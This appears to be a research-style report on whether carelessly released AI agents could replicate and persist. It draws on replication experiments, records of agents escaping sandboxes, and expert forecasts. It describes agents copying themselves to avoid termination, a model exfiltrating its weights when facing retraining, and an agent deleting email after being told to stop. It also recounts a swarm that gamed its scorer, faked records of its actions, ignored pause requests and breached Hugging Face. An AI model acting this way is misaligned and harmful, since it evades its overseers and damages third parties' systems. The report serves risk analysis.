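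A carelessly released agent would not come with such tools, but the scaffold experiments show that agents can write useful tools for themselves. The worm also changed its own code several times after an attempt failed, though this was self-improvement only if the changes helped.

### Whether agents copy themselves without instructions

Air and colleagues discuss two threat models. In one, criminals or governments deliberately launch agents that spread. In the other, an agent copies itself on its own initiative. Their experiments are closer to the first, since the researchers told the agents to replicate. Careless release falls between the two, since the owner doesn't want copies but the agent may make them if that helps with its task.

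Earlier studies had mostly told agents to copy themselves. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead put agents in charge of a service on a cluster, a group of machines managed together, and observed what they did under operational pressure. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at the same laboratory in Shanghai, then added a threat of termination in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They told agents to keep their service available while an automated process kept shutting down running copies of it. The process would also shut down any new copies started in the same place, so an agent could succeed only by setting up a separate deployment that the process did not touch.

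The study tested 21 model variants, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Eighteen started at least one new copy in some runs, but only seven set up a separate deployment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of runs, or 40% when it used extended reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 reached 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 40%. All reported rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per model, so small differences between models mean little.

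This is weak evidence that agents have a goal of escaping. The agents had permission to manage the cluster, and a human operator with the same instructions would probably have started another copy too. Starting the copy took a single command because the software was already packaged. The agents did not have to find a machine, pay for it or break into it.

The results are more worrying as evidence that agents make more copies than they need. Claude Sonnet 4 made more than three copies in 90% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80%, even though most of these copies did nothing to solve the problem. An agent told by its owner to keep a website online might similarly keep renting servers long after it had enough.

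By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. Attempts in laboratories usually need a strong trigger. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that trigger, the rate was 0.5%.

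### What the tests leave out

The agents in these experiments faced almost no opposition. Air and colleagues' targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and each held login details that real web applications rarely expose. The automated process in the Shanghai tests came closest to an opponent, but it followed a fixed pattern and never searched for the new deployments. Guan and colleagues chose not to give their worm any way to hide, so it would probably do worse on a network with an alert security team, though a malicious developer could add hiding features.

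Staying in operation requires the skills that agents seem to lack most. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. A system hiding from investigators has no score showing how well it is doing, and it may discover a mistake only when its machines go offline.

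An agent that rents its machines also has to get past payment and identity checks. These vary, and some GPU rental companies ask for very little. The software company's agent avoids the problem at first because it has a valid card. Air and colleagues put the rental price of one A100 chip, which can run either of the smaller Qwen3.6 models, at $1–2 an hour. A card with a $10,000 limit would keep one copy running for about seven to fourteen months, or a hundred copies for two to four days. But all the copies would depend on one account, and the software company could cancel the card on Monday morning.

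Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two H100 chips, at $5–8 an hour, and about 119 gigabytes of storage. The most capable models need much more hardware. Few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. A system could move to a smaller model to spread, but it might lose some of the skills it needs to avoid detection.

### How open-weight models change the problem

If a stray agent depends on a closed model, the model's developer can read the agent's messages, limit how many it sends, and stop every copy at once by closing the accounts they use. None of this works against a copy that runs open weights on its own machine. Guan and colleagues point out that the safeguards of commercial AI platforms are irrelevant to a worm that doesn't use those platforms. The model's refusals are little help either, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training by training the model further.

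A hosting company can still turn off the machines it rents out, whichever model they are running, but it first has to identify which ones are running copies. If copies are spread across several hosts and the networks of dozens of unsuspecting businesses, no single company can shut them all down.

Starting with a closed model may not prevent this. In Air and colleagues' experiments, closed models installed an open one on the target. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, without anyone suggesting it. A stray agent could do the same and leave its original model behind. The new copies would have the old scaffold and instructions but different weights, so it is debatable whether the original system would have survived, though this would hardly matter to the owners of the infected machines.

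AISI's December 2025 report estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, a smaller gap than two years earlier. If that still holds, an open model that can copy itself as well as a given closed model would typically be available to anyone within a year. The gap is probably longer for models small enough to run on one chip, although Qwen3.6-27B's results suggest that small models are catching up quickly on this task.

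### How large a stray population could become

METR's 2024 analysis *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* makes the case for worrying about replication on its own, and treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. Kinniment and colleagues had already argued that once a system can replicate, people have to consider what it could do with years of running time and "thousands or millions of copies". The copies could commit ordinary crimes such as blackmail on an enormous scale, or spend their income on improving themselves.

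Rental costs suggest that a population of thousands of copies is much more plausible than one of millions. At $1–2 an hour, a thousand copies that each rent an A100 would cost roughly $9–18 million a year, which a successful criminal operation might manage. A million copies would cost $9–18 billion, and customers spending that much on GPUs are hard to overlook. These figures aren't a strict limit, because stolen machines are free and several copies can share one model.

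*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* argues that if an agent can earn more per hour than its GPU costs, its numbers will grow exponentially, though they will probably level off. Early versions are likely to be "very dumb", and people could stop them if they became too disruptive. But once a system can also adapt well enough to hide and resist shutdown, the essay puts the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60%. It argues that the population would evolve to survive better, because defenders delete the copies that are easiest to find.

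Selection of this kind requires copies that differ and pass on their differences. Exact copies of the same weights don't differ, but edits to the scaffold could create differences, and Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes edited its own code. It is unknown whether this would produce better survivors faster than security companies produce better defences. The essay's 60% figure is a personal guess.

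Others see replication alone as a minor danger. A larger population of copies does more work but is easier to detect, and law enforcement can cut off payments for compute even if it can't prevent every crime that brings in the money. The copies would also compete with companies and governments that have far more GPUs and access to the same or better models.

The two views could both be right. Dozens or hundreds of separate groups of copies, each with its own accounts and machines, might be very hard to wipe out completely even if they could never get more than a small fraction of the world's GPUs. On the present evidence, a persistent nuisance that authorities can't fully eliminate seems more plausible than a rapidly growing rival to the AI companies. That outcome would satisfy the survival premise, but the argument would still depend mainly on the premises about growth and harm.

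### Why safety policies stopped tracking replication separately

AI companies' safety policies have moved towards the less worried view. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, originally listed autonomous replication as an ability that would trigger its third level of safeguards. Air and colleagues report that the 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and that the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for that level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved it from a tracked category to a research category in 2025, so it no longer holds up a model's release.

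AISI's scores were climbing steeply over the period when the companies made these changes, so poor test results don't explain the changes. The most likely explanation is that replication does serious harm only in combination with other abilities, such as advanced hacking or AI research. An agent that can copy itself but do little else mainly adds to someone's server bill. If a company already has thresholds for those other abilities, a separate one for replication adds little.

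This reasoning works better for a company's own closed models than for careless release in general. Anthropic and OpenAI guard their weights and can cut off a customer whose agent gets out of control, so their models' ability to replicate matters less. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, nobody can withhold the weights. In Air and colleagues' tests, every model that copied its own weights to another machine was available for anyone to download.

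## Observed cases: worms, careless releases and test accidents

Real incidents are the only evidence of how often people release programs onto the open internet and what the damage costs, because replication tests only show what an agent can do on a prepared network. The oldest of these incidents involve no AI.

### Two worms without AI

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that did nothing except spread, by exploiting flaws in common network programs and guessing weak passwords. Morris didn't want anyone to notice it, so he made each new copy check whether the machine already had one. If the answer was yes, one of the two copies would quit. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by faking a yes, so Morris made the worm ignore that answer one time in seven.

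Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would reach the same machine. A machine it reached 70 times would end up with about ten surplus copies, and within hours many machines were too slow to use. The usual count of 6,000 infected machines comes from a guess that the internet had about 60,000 machines and that the worm had reached a tenth of them. The appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site.

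Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but it had clogged the network so badly that the instructions arrived too late. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm's code and published fixes within about a day. Some sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the fixes.

The Morris worm is the closest historical match to a careless release. Morris had foreseen the danger and built in a safeguard, then weakened it for a sensible reason. He knew he had no permission to enter the machines, and he launched the worm from MIT's network to hide its origin, but most of the damage happened because he misjudged how fast it would spread.

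SQL Slammer, which appeared on January 25, 2003, spread far faster. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone knocked out cash machines, delayed flights and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle. Loose estimates put the cost at around $1 billion.

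Network operators stopped Slammer by blocking the kind of traffic it used. The worm was stored only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it, but an unpatched machine could soon be infected again. Security companies were still detecting it in 2016. Slammer is good evidence that unwanted software can do serious harm, and survive in small numbers for years, without any intelligence or ability to improve. It doesn't show how careless people are, because nobody has identified its author.

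An AI agent would spread much more slowly than Slammer, which was only 376 bytes long. The model in Air and colleagues' tests is 119 gigabytes, about 300 million times as large. At Slammer's initial speed, one copy becomes 75,000 in a little over two minutes. If an agent's copies doubled once an hour, the same growth would take 16 hours, which would give defenders time to react. However, each of the two worms relied on a fixed set of tricks, so people could stop it by closing a few security holes. Guan and colleagues' AI-driven worm kept returning to machines where it had failed and trying something else.

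### Agents that people put online themselves

The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT in March 2023. It ran GPT-4 in a loop with web access, file storage and the ability to execute code. It often got stuck, repeating searches and running up bills for the model. One user gave a version called ChaosGPT the joke goal of destroying humanity and switched off the main precaution, which was to require the user's approval at each step. ChaosGPT looked up powerful weapons, tried to enlist a second AI agent, which declined, and posted threats on Twitter until Twitter suspended the account. It did no damage because it was incompetent.

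By 2026 the agents were much better, and people trusted them with more. OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, runs on the user's computer and receives instructions through messaging apps. Many users connect it to their email, files and browser and leave it running day and night.

Even a specialist was careless with OpenClaw. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, reported in February 2026 that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email in bulk. She had told it to ask before acting, but the agent lost that instruction when it shortened its own history. It kept deleting after she messaged it to stop, so she ran to the computer and shut it down. The same month, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular Python library, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character.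 The agent's anonymous owner later said he had hardly supervised it.

Moltbook, a social network for such agents, opened in January 2026. Posts about founding a religion and hiding from humans attracted a lot of attention, although people had prompted or written many of them. Poor security was the more serious problem. The company Wiz found that anyone could access the site's database, which included about 1.5 million login tokens for agents. It also found that those agents had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of nearly 90 agents per owner. An attacker with the tokens could have posted as any agent on the site, and other agents might have followed the instructions in those posts.

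OpenClaw agents modify themselves in a limited way. They can write new tools and edit the text files that hold their memory and personality. It is unclear whether this makes them better over time, and it could make them less safe, since Shao and colleagues found that an agent's own notes were enough to weaken its refusals.

Automaton, an open-source agent published in February 2026 by a start-up called Conway Research, went much further, at least in its advertising. The company promoted it as able to earn the money it needs to run, improve itself and replicate without a human. Each agent is designed to have a cryptocurrency wallet and to be able to rewrite its own code, pay for new machines and start copies on them. An agent that runs out of money stops. The design matches the careless-release scenario almost point by point, except that the agents pay for their machines instead of stealing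 them. But the design is not evidence that any of these agents covered its costs for long, and an agent that pays for commercial models to do its reasoning would stop if their developers closed its account.

These cases strongly support the release premise. Large numbers of people gave agents live internet access, payment methods and permission to edit themselves, without being tricked, because it was useful or fun. With so many users, even a tiny risk per person adds up. The harm so far has been small, consisting of lost email, leaked credentials and an insulting blog post, and owners could end most of it by closing a program.

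### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and left out some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes shared an internal store of software packages, which became the weak point.

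The trouble had started two months earlier, while OpenAI was training new research models. On May 12 an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. By May 26 agents had used the store to reach the internet.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. According to its technical report, an internal team saw some of the activity in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the holes it had found and restarted the tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises these events as warnings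 that the company missed or failed to act on.

Agents set up a new message board the next day. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website.

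They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, and impossible tasks strongly influenced which ones took part. The benchmark included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

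Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce any task's flag without solving the task. Some had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to expect the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. One idea was to search Hugging Face for other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed, and breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing.

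Some agents looked for security flaws, some searched for passwords, and some coordinated the others. While it was active, one agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but produce information for the group. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. But agents also duplicated each other's work, blocked each other's programs and ignored requests to pause.

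On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day, agents broke into the company's systems. They ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained internal credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service.

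Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. Commercial AI models were little help to its investigators because their safeguards couldn't distinguish responding to an attack from carrying one out. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own machines to help work out what had happened, though open weights also make a stray agent harder to shut down.

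Many agents recognised that the attack was wrong. Some wrote that it was clearly unethical and left the board. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. The refusals had little effect because one agent's discovery stayed on the board for all the others to use.

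OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the intrusion, but it still couldn't identify the agents' maker.

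Meanwhile the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and it found the link to Hugging Face a day later. That was 55 days after agents had first reached the internet through the store. The main failure was in escalation, since people inside the company had noticed parts of the problem weeks earlier.

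By this report's definitions, this was an escape, because OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated. But it was close to careless to let a run continue after responders knew its agents were communicating through a back channel. A smaller company would probably have had weaker barriers and less monitoring.

The case is weak evidence for the survival premise. The agents were skilled at breaking into machines and hard to notice, but they depended on a model that OpenAI was running on its own hardware. They took over other people's servers but did not move to them, and when a large share of the runs ended, the activity at Hugging Face fell sharply.

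This case shows some growth, though much less than the premise requires. The agents built shared tools and improved them over several days, including one for faking the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained such fakes, all of them small. This was self-improvement in the sense of better tools, but it took place on a laboratory's hardware, left the weights unchanged and did not raise the agents' scores. The more important change had come earlier, during an OpenAI training run that contributed to the main model. Attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more common during that run, and the training reinforced them.

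METR's account has some limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI had requested. OpenAI could also remove confidential material, and it provided about $400,000 of free model use. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which often made mistakes, for much of the reading, and they couldn't run new tests on the main model. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it, and the two organisations' accounts agree on the main events.

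### Other test accidents

The July attack was not the only case. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic had found that its Claude models breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some dating back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

AISI had a similar problem when it ran one security exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. MINT's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports that 17 of the 19 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. About 8% of runs is a high rate for an organisation whose job is to test dangerous systems safely.

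Several accidents involved one contractor, the security-testing company Irregular. In one case, it had mistakenly connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and the name it had invented for a target matched a real website, which the model broke into. In a test in May, Google's Gemini guessed passwords and got into the websites of three real companies. Google blamed "mistaken identity" and stressed that the model had stopped each time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays a report by The Verge. Irregular was also involved in a similar incident with Meta. Google disclosed nothing about the Gemini break-ins until the Wall Street Journal asked, a point TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) also stresses. The public count of such incidents is therefore probably too low.

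YAC News reported in September 2026 that Australia had begun a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent read non-public files on an internal government server and wrote files to it (*OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents*).

The most informative of the later cases happened in October, after all this publicity. Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It told them to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. The problems supposedly came from a benchmark run by Epoch AI, so the agents went to Epoch's real website, though nobody had asked Epoch for permission.

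On October 20, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's website. Epoch noticed and set up a channel for them to write to its staff. In three hours, Epoch received 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees, and more than 36,000 requests to a decoy it had planted, as TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports. The testers then moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents worked out that it was a copy and got back to the original. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) states that the agents got no private data. The tests stopped on November 2, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

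Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. If the identification is right, the case weakens the idea that the July attack happened because of a quirk in one unreleased OpenAI model. The October agents ran with the safeguards of Google's public interface switched on, and they too set up a shared message board. But their instructions encouraged misbehaviour much more strongly than ordinary instructions would.

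This also came close to meeting the full definition of a careless release. The testers meant no harm, but they gave persistent agents live internet access without an adequate way to keep them off other people's systems. Trajectory Labs later admitted that its procedures had been inadequate.

### Whether such a swarm could take over the internet

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sees the July attack as an early version of something much worse. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, he warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar behaviour could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", meaning a network of hijacked machines under common control. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that he put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.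 The period he gave runs from March to September 2027 and has not ended, so the absence of such a botnet so far isn't evidence against his warning.

Others emphasize poor security and say the agents were simply trying to finish their tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message boards as "civilizations", and critics replied that this drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility and its lax monitoring, according to a September article in Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to a July article in Fortune (2026).

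In transcripts that came out a month after the July article, agents described the attack as arguably unauthorised and carried on. This contradicts the article's claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking. The agents' pursuit of their tasks doesn't explain everything they did either, because OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group later.

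That fits Omohundro's prediction that systems will acquire resources for almost any goal. His prediction that they will protect themselves and resist being switched off fits less well, because agents willingly crashed their own runs to help the group. However, an individual run may not be what such an agent would protect.

The critics are probably right that better security would have prevented the attack. OpenAI found afterwards that its normal instructions and software for ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own figures, produced when it already knew what to look for. But even if the figures are accurate, the precautions only help when owners use them. The careless-release scenario is about owners who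 don't, and lax security and an agent that pursues its task too hard are enough for it to happen.

The July swarm ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, but someone else was paying to run its model. The persistent botnet in Amodei's forecast would have to keep its own supply of suitable chips while security companies and governments searched for it. Its weak point would be the few machines running the model, as in Guan and colleagues' experiment.

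The Conficker worm hijacked millions of Windows machines from 2008 onwards without any AI, and the internet kept working. A large AI-run botnet within Amodei's window therefore seems possible, but control of the entire internet seems unlikely. The incidents of 2026 give little support for either, because no agent in them is known to have kept itself running on machines outside its operators' control.

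### The outages of November 2026

When several large computer systems failed in mid-November, many people suspected that Amodei's prediction had come true early. Microsoft's email and office services went down on November 12. The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide, and problems at United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency followed. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence could be responsible, although Mullin himself was 98% sure the failures weren't cyberattacks.

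The official explanations are ordinary technical problems. Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect from July that went unnoticed until traffic rose while about 14% of server capacity was unavailable. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. The FAA blamed a flood of connection attempts that destabilised old equipment while a contractor was installing a new router. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause, and the FAA's head said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Both investigations were still at an early stage.

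The other failures had separate causes. TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026) lists a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, a botched internal update at Apple, and maintenance and security patches at the National Security Agency. The cluster was also less unusual than it looked. Downdetector, which collects outage complaints, received nearly 6 million US reports in a week, the most in a year. But *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

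The outages are therefore not evidence that anyone has released a dangerous system, but they are relevant to the harm premise because they show how little it takes to cause serious disruption. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that the aviation failure alone led to more than 18,000 cancelled flights. A stray agent could accidentally overload fragile equipment in the same way, and people might take days to tell the two kinds of outage apart.

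AI may also have contributed to the outages indirectly. Models now find security flaws so quickly that companies are rushing to patch their software, and hurried patches cause failures. Some experts doubt that AI contributed even in this way. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were cascading failures of a kind engineers have known about for decades, and had nothing to do with AI-written code.

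## Forecasts and expert surveys on "a decade or two"

Amodei's warning about a botnet covers at most the next year. The timing premise covers a decade or two, and most of the evidence on it is informed opinion. Some of the earliest answers about this scenario come from Alexander Kruel's interviews, which Gyrodiot (2020) dates to 2011–2013 in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. XiXiDu was Kruel's forum name.

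### What researchers told Kruel

Kruel emailed questions to experts for LessWrong, a community blog where many readers already worried about AI. He asked by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of roughly human-level AI, assuming no global catastrophe stopped progress. He then asked how likely such a system with a 100-gigabit internet connection would be to modify itself into something massively superhuman within hours, days or five years. He also asked about human extinction from "badly done" AI.

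| Person | Dates for human-level AI (10% / 50% / 90%) | Massively superhuman within hours / days / five years | Extinction from badly done AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2018 / 2028 / 2050 | Could be very fast or impossible | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" within a year of human-level AI |
| J. Storrs Hall, independent scientist | 2020 / 2030 / 2040 | Depends on the price of computing | Unlikely but not inconceivable |
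| Pei Wang, AI researcher | 2020 / 2030 / 2050 | Unconvinced that it is possible | Declined to give a probability |
| Richard Carrier, historian | 2020 / 2040 / 2080 | About 0 / about 0 / at least 33%, if it started then with funding | Below 10^-20 |
| Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 5% / 50% / 90% | 0.01% this century |
| Brandon Rohrer, roboticist | 2032 / 2052 / 2072 | Below 1% | Below 1% |
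| Tim Finin, computer scientist | In 20 / 100 / 200 years | 0.01% / 0.01% / 1% | 0.1% |
| Pat Hayes, AI researcher | Rejected the question | Zero | Zero |

Hall and Wang answered a later version of the first question, about AI as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Nilsson instead used his own test, whether AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people.

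Legg, who was among the most worried, called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. According to TIME, he later made a habit of discussing the risks, and how soon such AI might arrive, with DeepMind job applicants. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who invented the Gödel machine, was more confident about rapid growth. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he rated the chance of self-modification to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days as "high for the next few decades" and the chance of being wiped out as "low for the next few months", though the second answer may have been a joke.

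The sample was not representative. Kruel published answers from about three dozen people, including a historian, a statistician and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. He wrote first to Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, and got no reply. Eleven others wrote back but gave no answers he could publish under their names. One of them considered speculation about AI a waste of time, and another felt too poorly informed to answer. People with strong views, or at least an interest in the subject, were probably more willing to give numbers. Several respondents objected to the term "human-level" because computers were already far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

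Carrier divided badly done AI into two types, and his 10^-20 refers to the second. The first type has more power than its makers intended, but people can still take that power away, so extinction is almost ruled out by definition. The second type can stop people from taking its power away. Carrier gave it a 33–67% chance of causing extinction if someone built it, but he put the chance of anyone building it below 10^-20, because AI depends on power grids, servers and cables that people can disconnect.

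AI's dependence on human infrastructure is a good reason for a low estimate, but not one nearly as low as Carrier's. Someone who had made one forecast at those odds every second since the Big Bang would have less than a 1% chance of having been wrong even once. The risk that the argument contains a mistake matters far more. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw in it, and a 1% chance of disaster given the flaw, the probability of disaster would be at least 10^-5, a million billion times Carrier's estimate.

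Carrier gave one of the lowest extinction estimates in the series, but he took the weaker scenario much more seriously. He thought this first type of badly done AI was probably inevitable and would likely kill some people before others got it under control. That is roughly the kind of accident that "careless release" refers to.

Nilsson thought a human-level system had a 90% chance of becoming superhuman within five years, but he put the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand. Evidently, someone can accept the growth premise without accepting the harm premise, at least in its extreme form.

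Carrier and Hall also expected self-improvement to go faster if human-level AI arrived later, because computing would be cheaper by then. Hall gave the example of 1970, when all the world's computers together might barely have run one such program, leaving no spare computing power for growth. By this reasoning, an early arrival is safer in one respect, although it leaves less time to prepare.

Some of the sceptics' reasons are now out of date. Hayes answered "zero" partly because nobody had demonstrated useful self-modification, which the scaffold experiments have since done. Paul Cohen, another AI researcher, thought that a machine able to read and understand text would become vastly more productive than people within days, weeks or months, but that building such a machine was well beyond anyone's ability. Language models can now read well enough to answer hard questions about almost any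 document, though people still dispute whether they understand what they read. They did not become vastly more productive than people within months of gaining this ability.

### The objection that AI is always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. In more than a third of them, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years away. That range is suspiciously convenient for forecasters, because it is near enough to make their work seem important but nobody will hold them to the prediction for a long time.

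Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced that result to a spreadsheet error. Both accepted her correction, which doesn't affect the clustering of predictions.

Kruel's interviews show a similar pattern. Eight of the people discussed here gave a date for a 50% chance, including Abram Demski, who chose 2027. Four of the eight dates are 15 to 18 years after 2012. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, again says AI is projected to reach human level "within roughly the next two decades".

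Predictions whose deadlines have passed also have a poor record. Every prediction made by 1995 that human-level AI would arrive within 25 years was wrong, because it had not arrived by 2020.

In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, the predicted date has moved earlier. The median estimate was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. It is now 2042, 16 years after 2026. If "twenty years" were only a habit, the date should have moved later by a year every year. A sceptic could reply that the researchers have now reached the usual range, but a fixed habit would not explain why their estimate started at 45 years and fell.

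Legg's forecast is a useful individual case because he kept the same date year after year. His middle estimate, 2028, was 17 years away in 2011 and is two years away now. At the end of 2011 he also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By 2019 researchers had separate programs for each of these abilities. DeepMind's Gato, a single system that could chat, caption images, play games and control a robot arm, came out in 2022. If Gato counts, Legg's prediction was about three years too early, which is decent for a forecast made before the deep-learning boom.

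### What time horizons add

Most of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected were not based on any measure of AI progress. METR's time horizons now provide one by estimating the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. At a 50% success rate, *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

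The rate of growth depends on the period. Over 2019–2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. The January table gives 89 days for the period since 2024, and later readings by AISI and Anthropic give about four months. To get from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, and a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, the trends would give these dates:

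| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |

Even the slower trend reaches a working year well within a decade. The trend supports the timing premise more strongly than any of Kruel's interviews because it is based on measured performance.

However, METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short, so nobody can say whether the trend has held since the spring of 2026. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but this matters much less than the lack of long tasks. At a doubling time of four months, a 20% reduction moves the dates by only about five weeks.

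The choice of tasks matters more than either. The tasks are mostly software problems that a program can score, and an agent fails half its attempts even at the stated horizon. A one-month time horizon on METR's tasks would therefore not mean that an agent could survive for a month on the internet.

### Where forecasts stand in 2026

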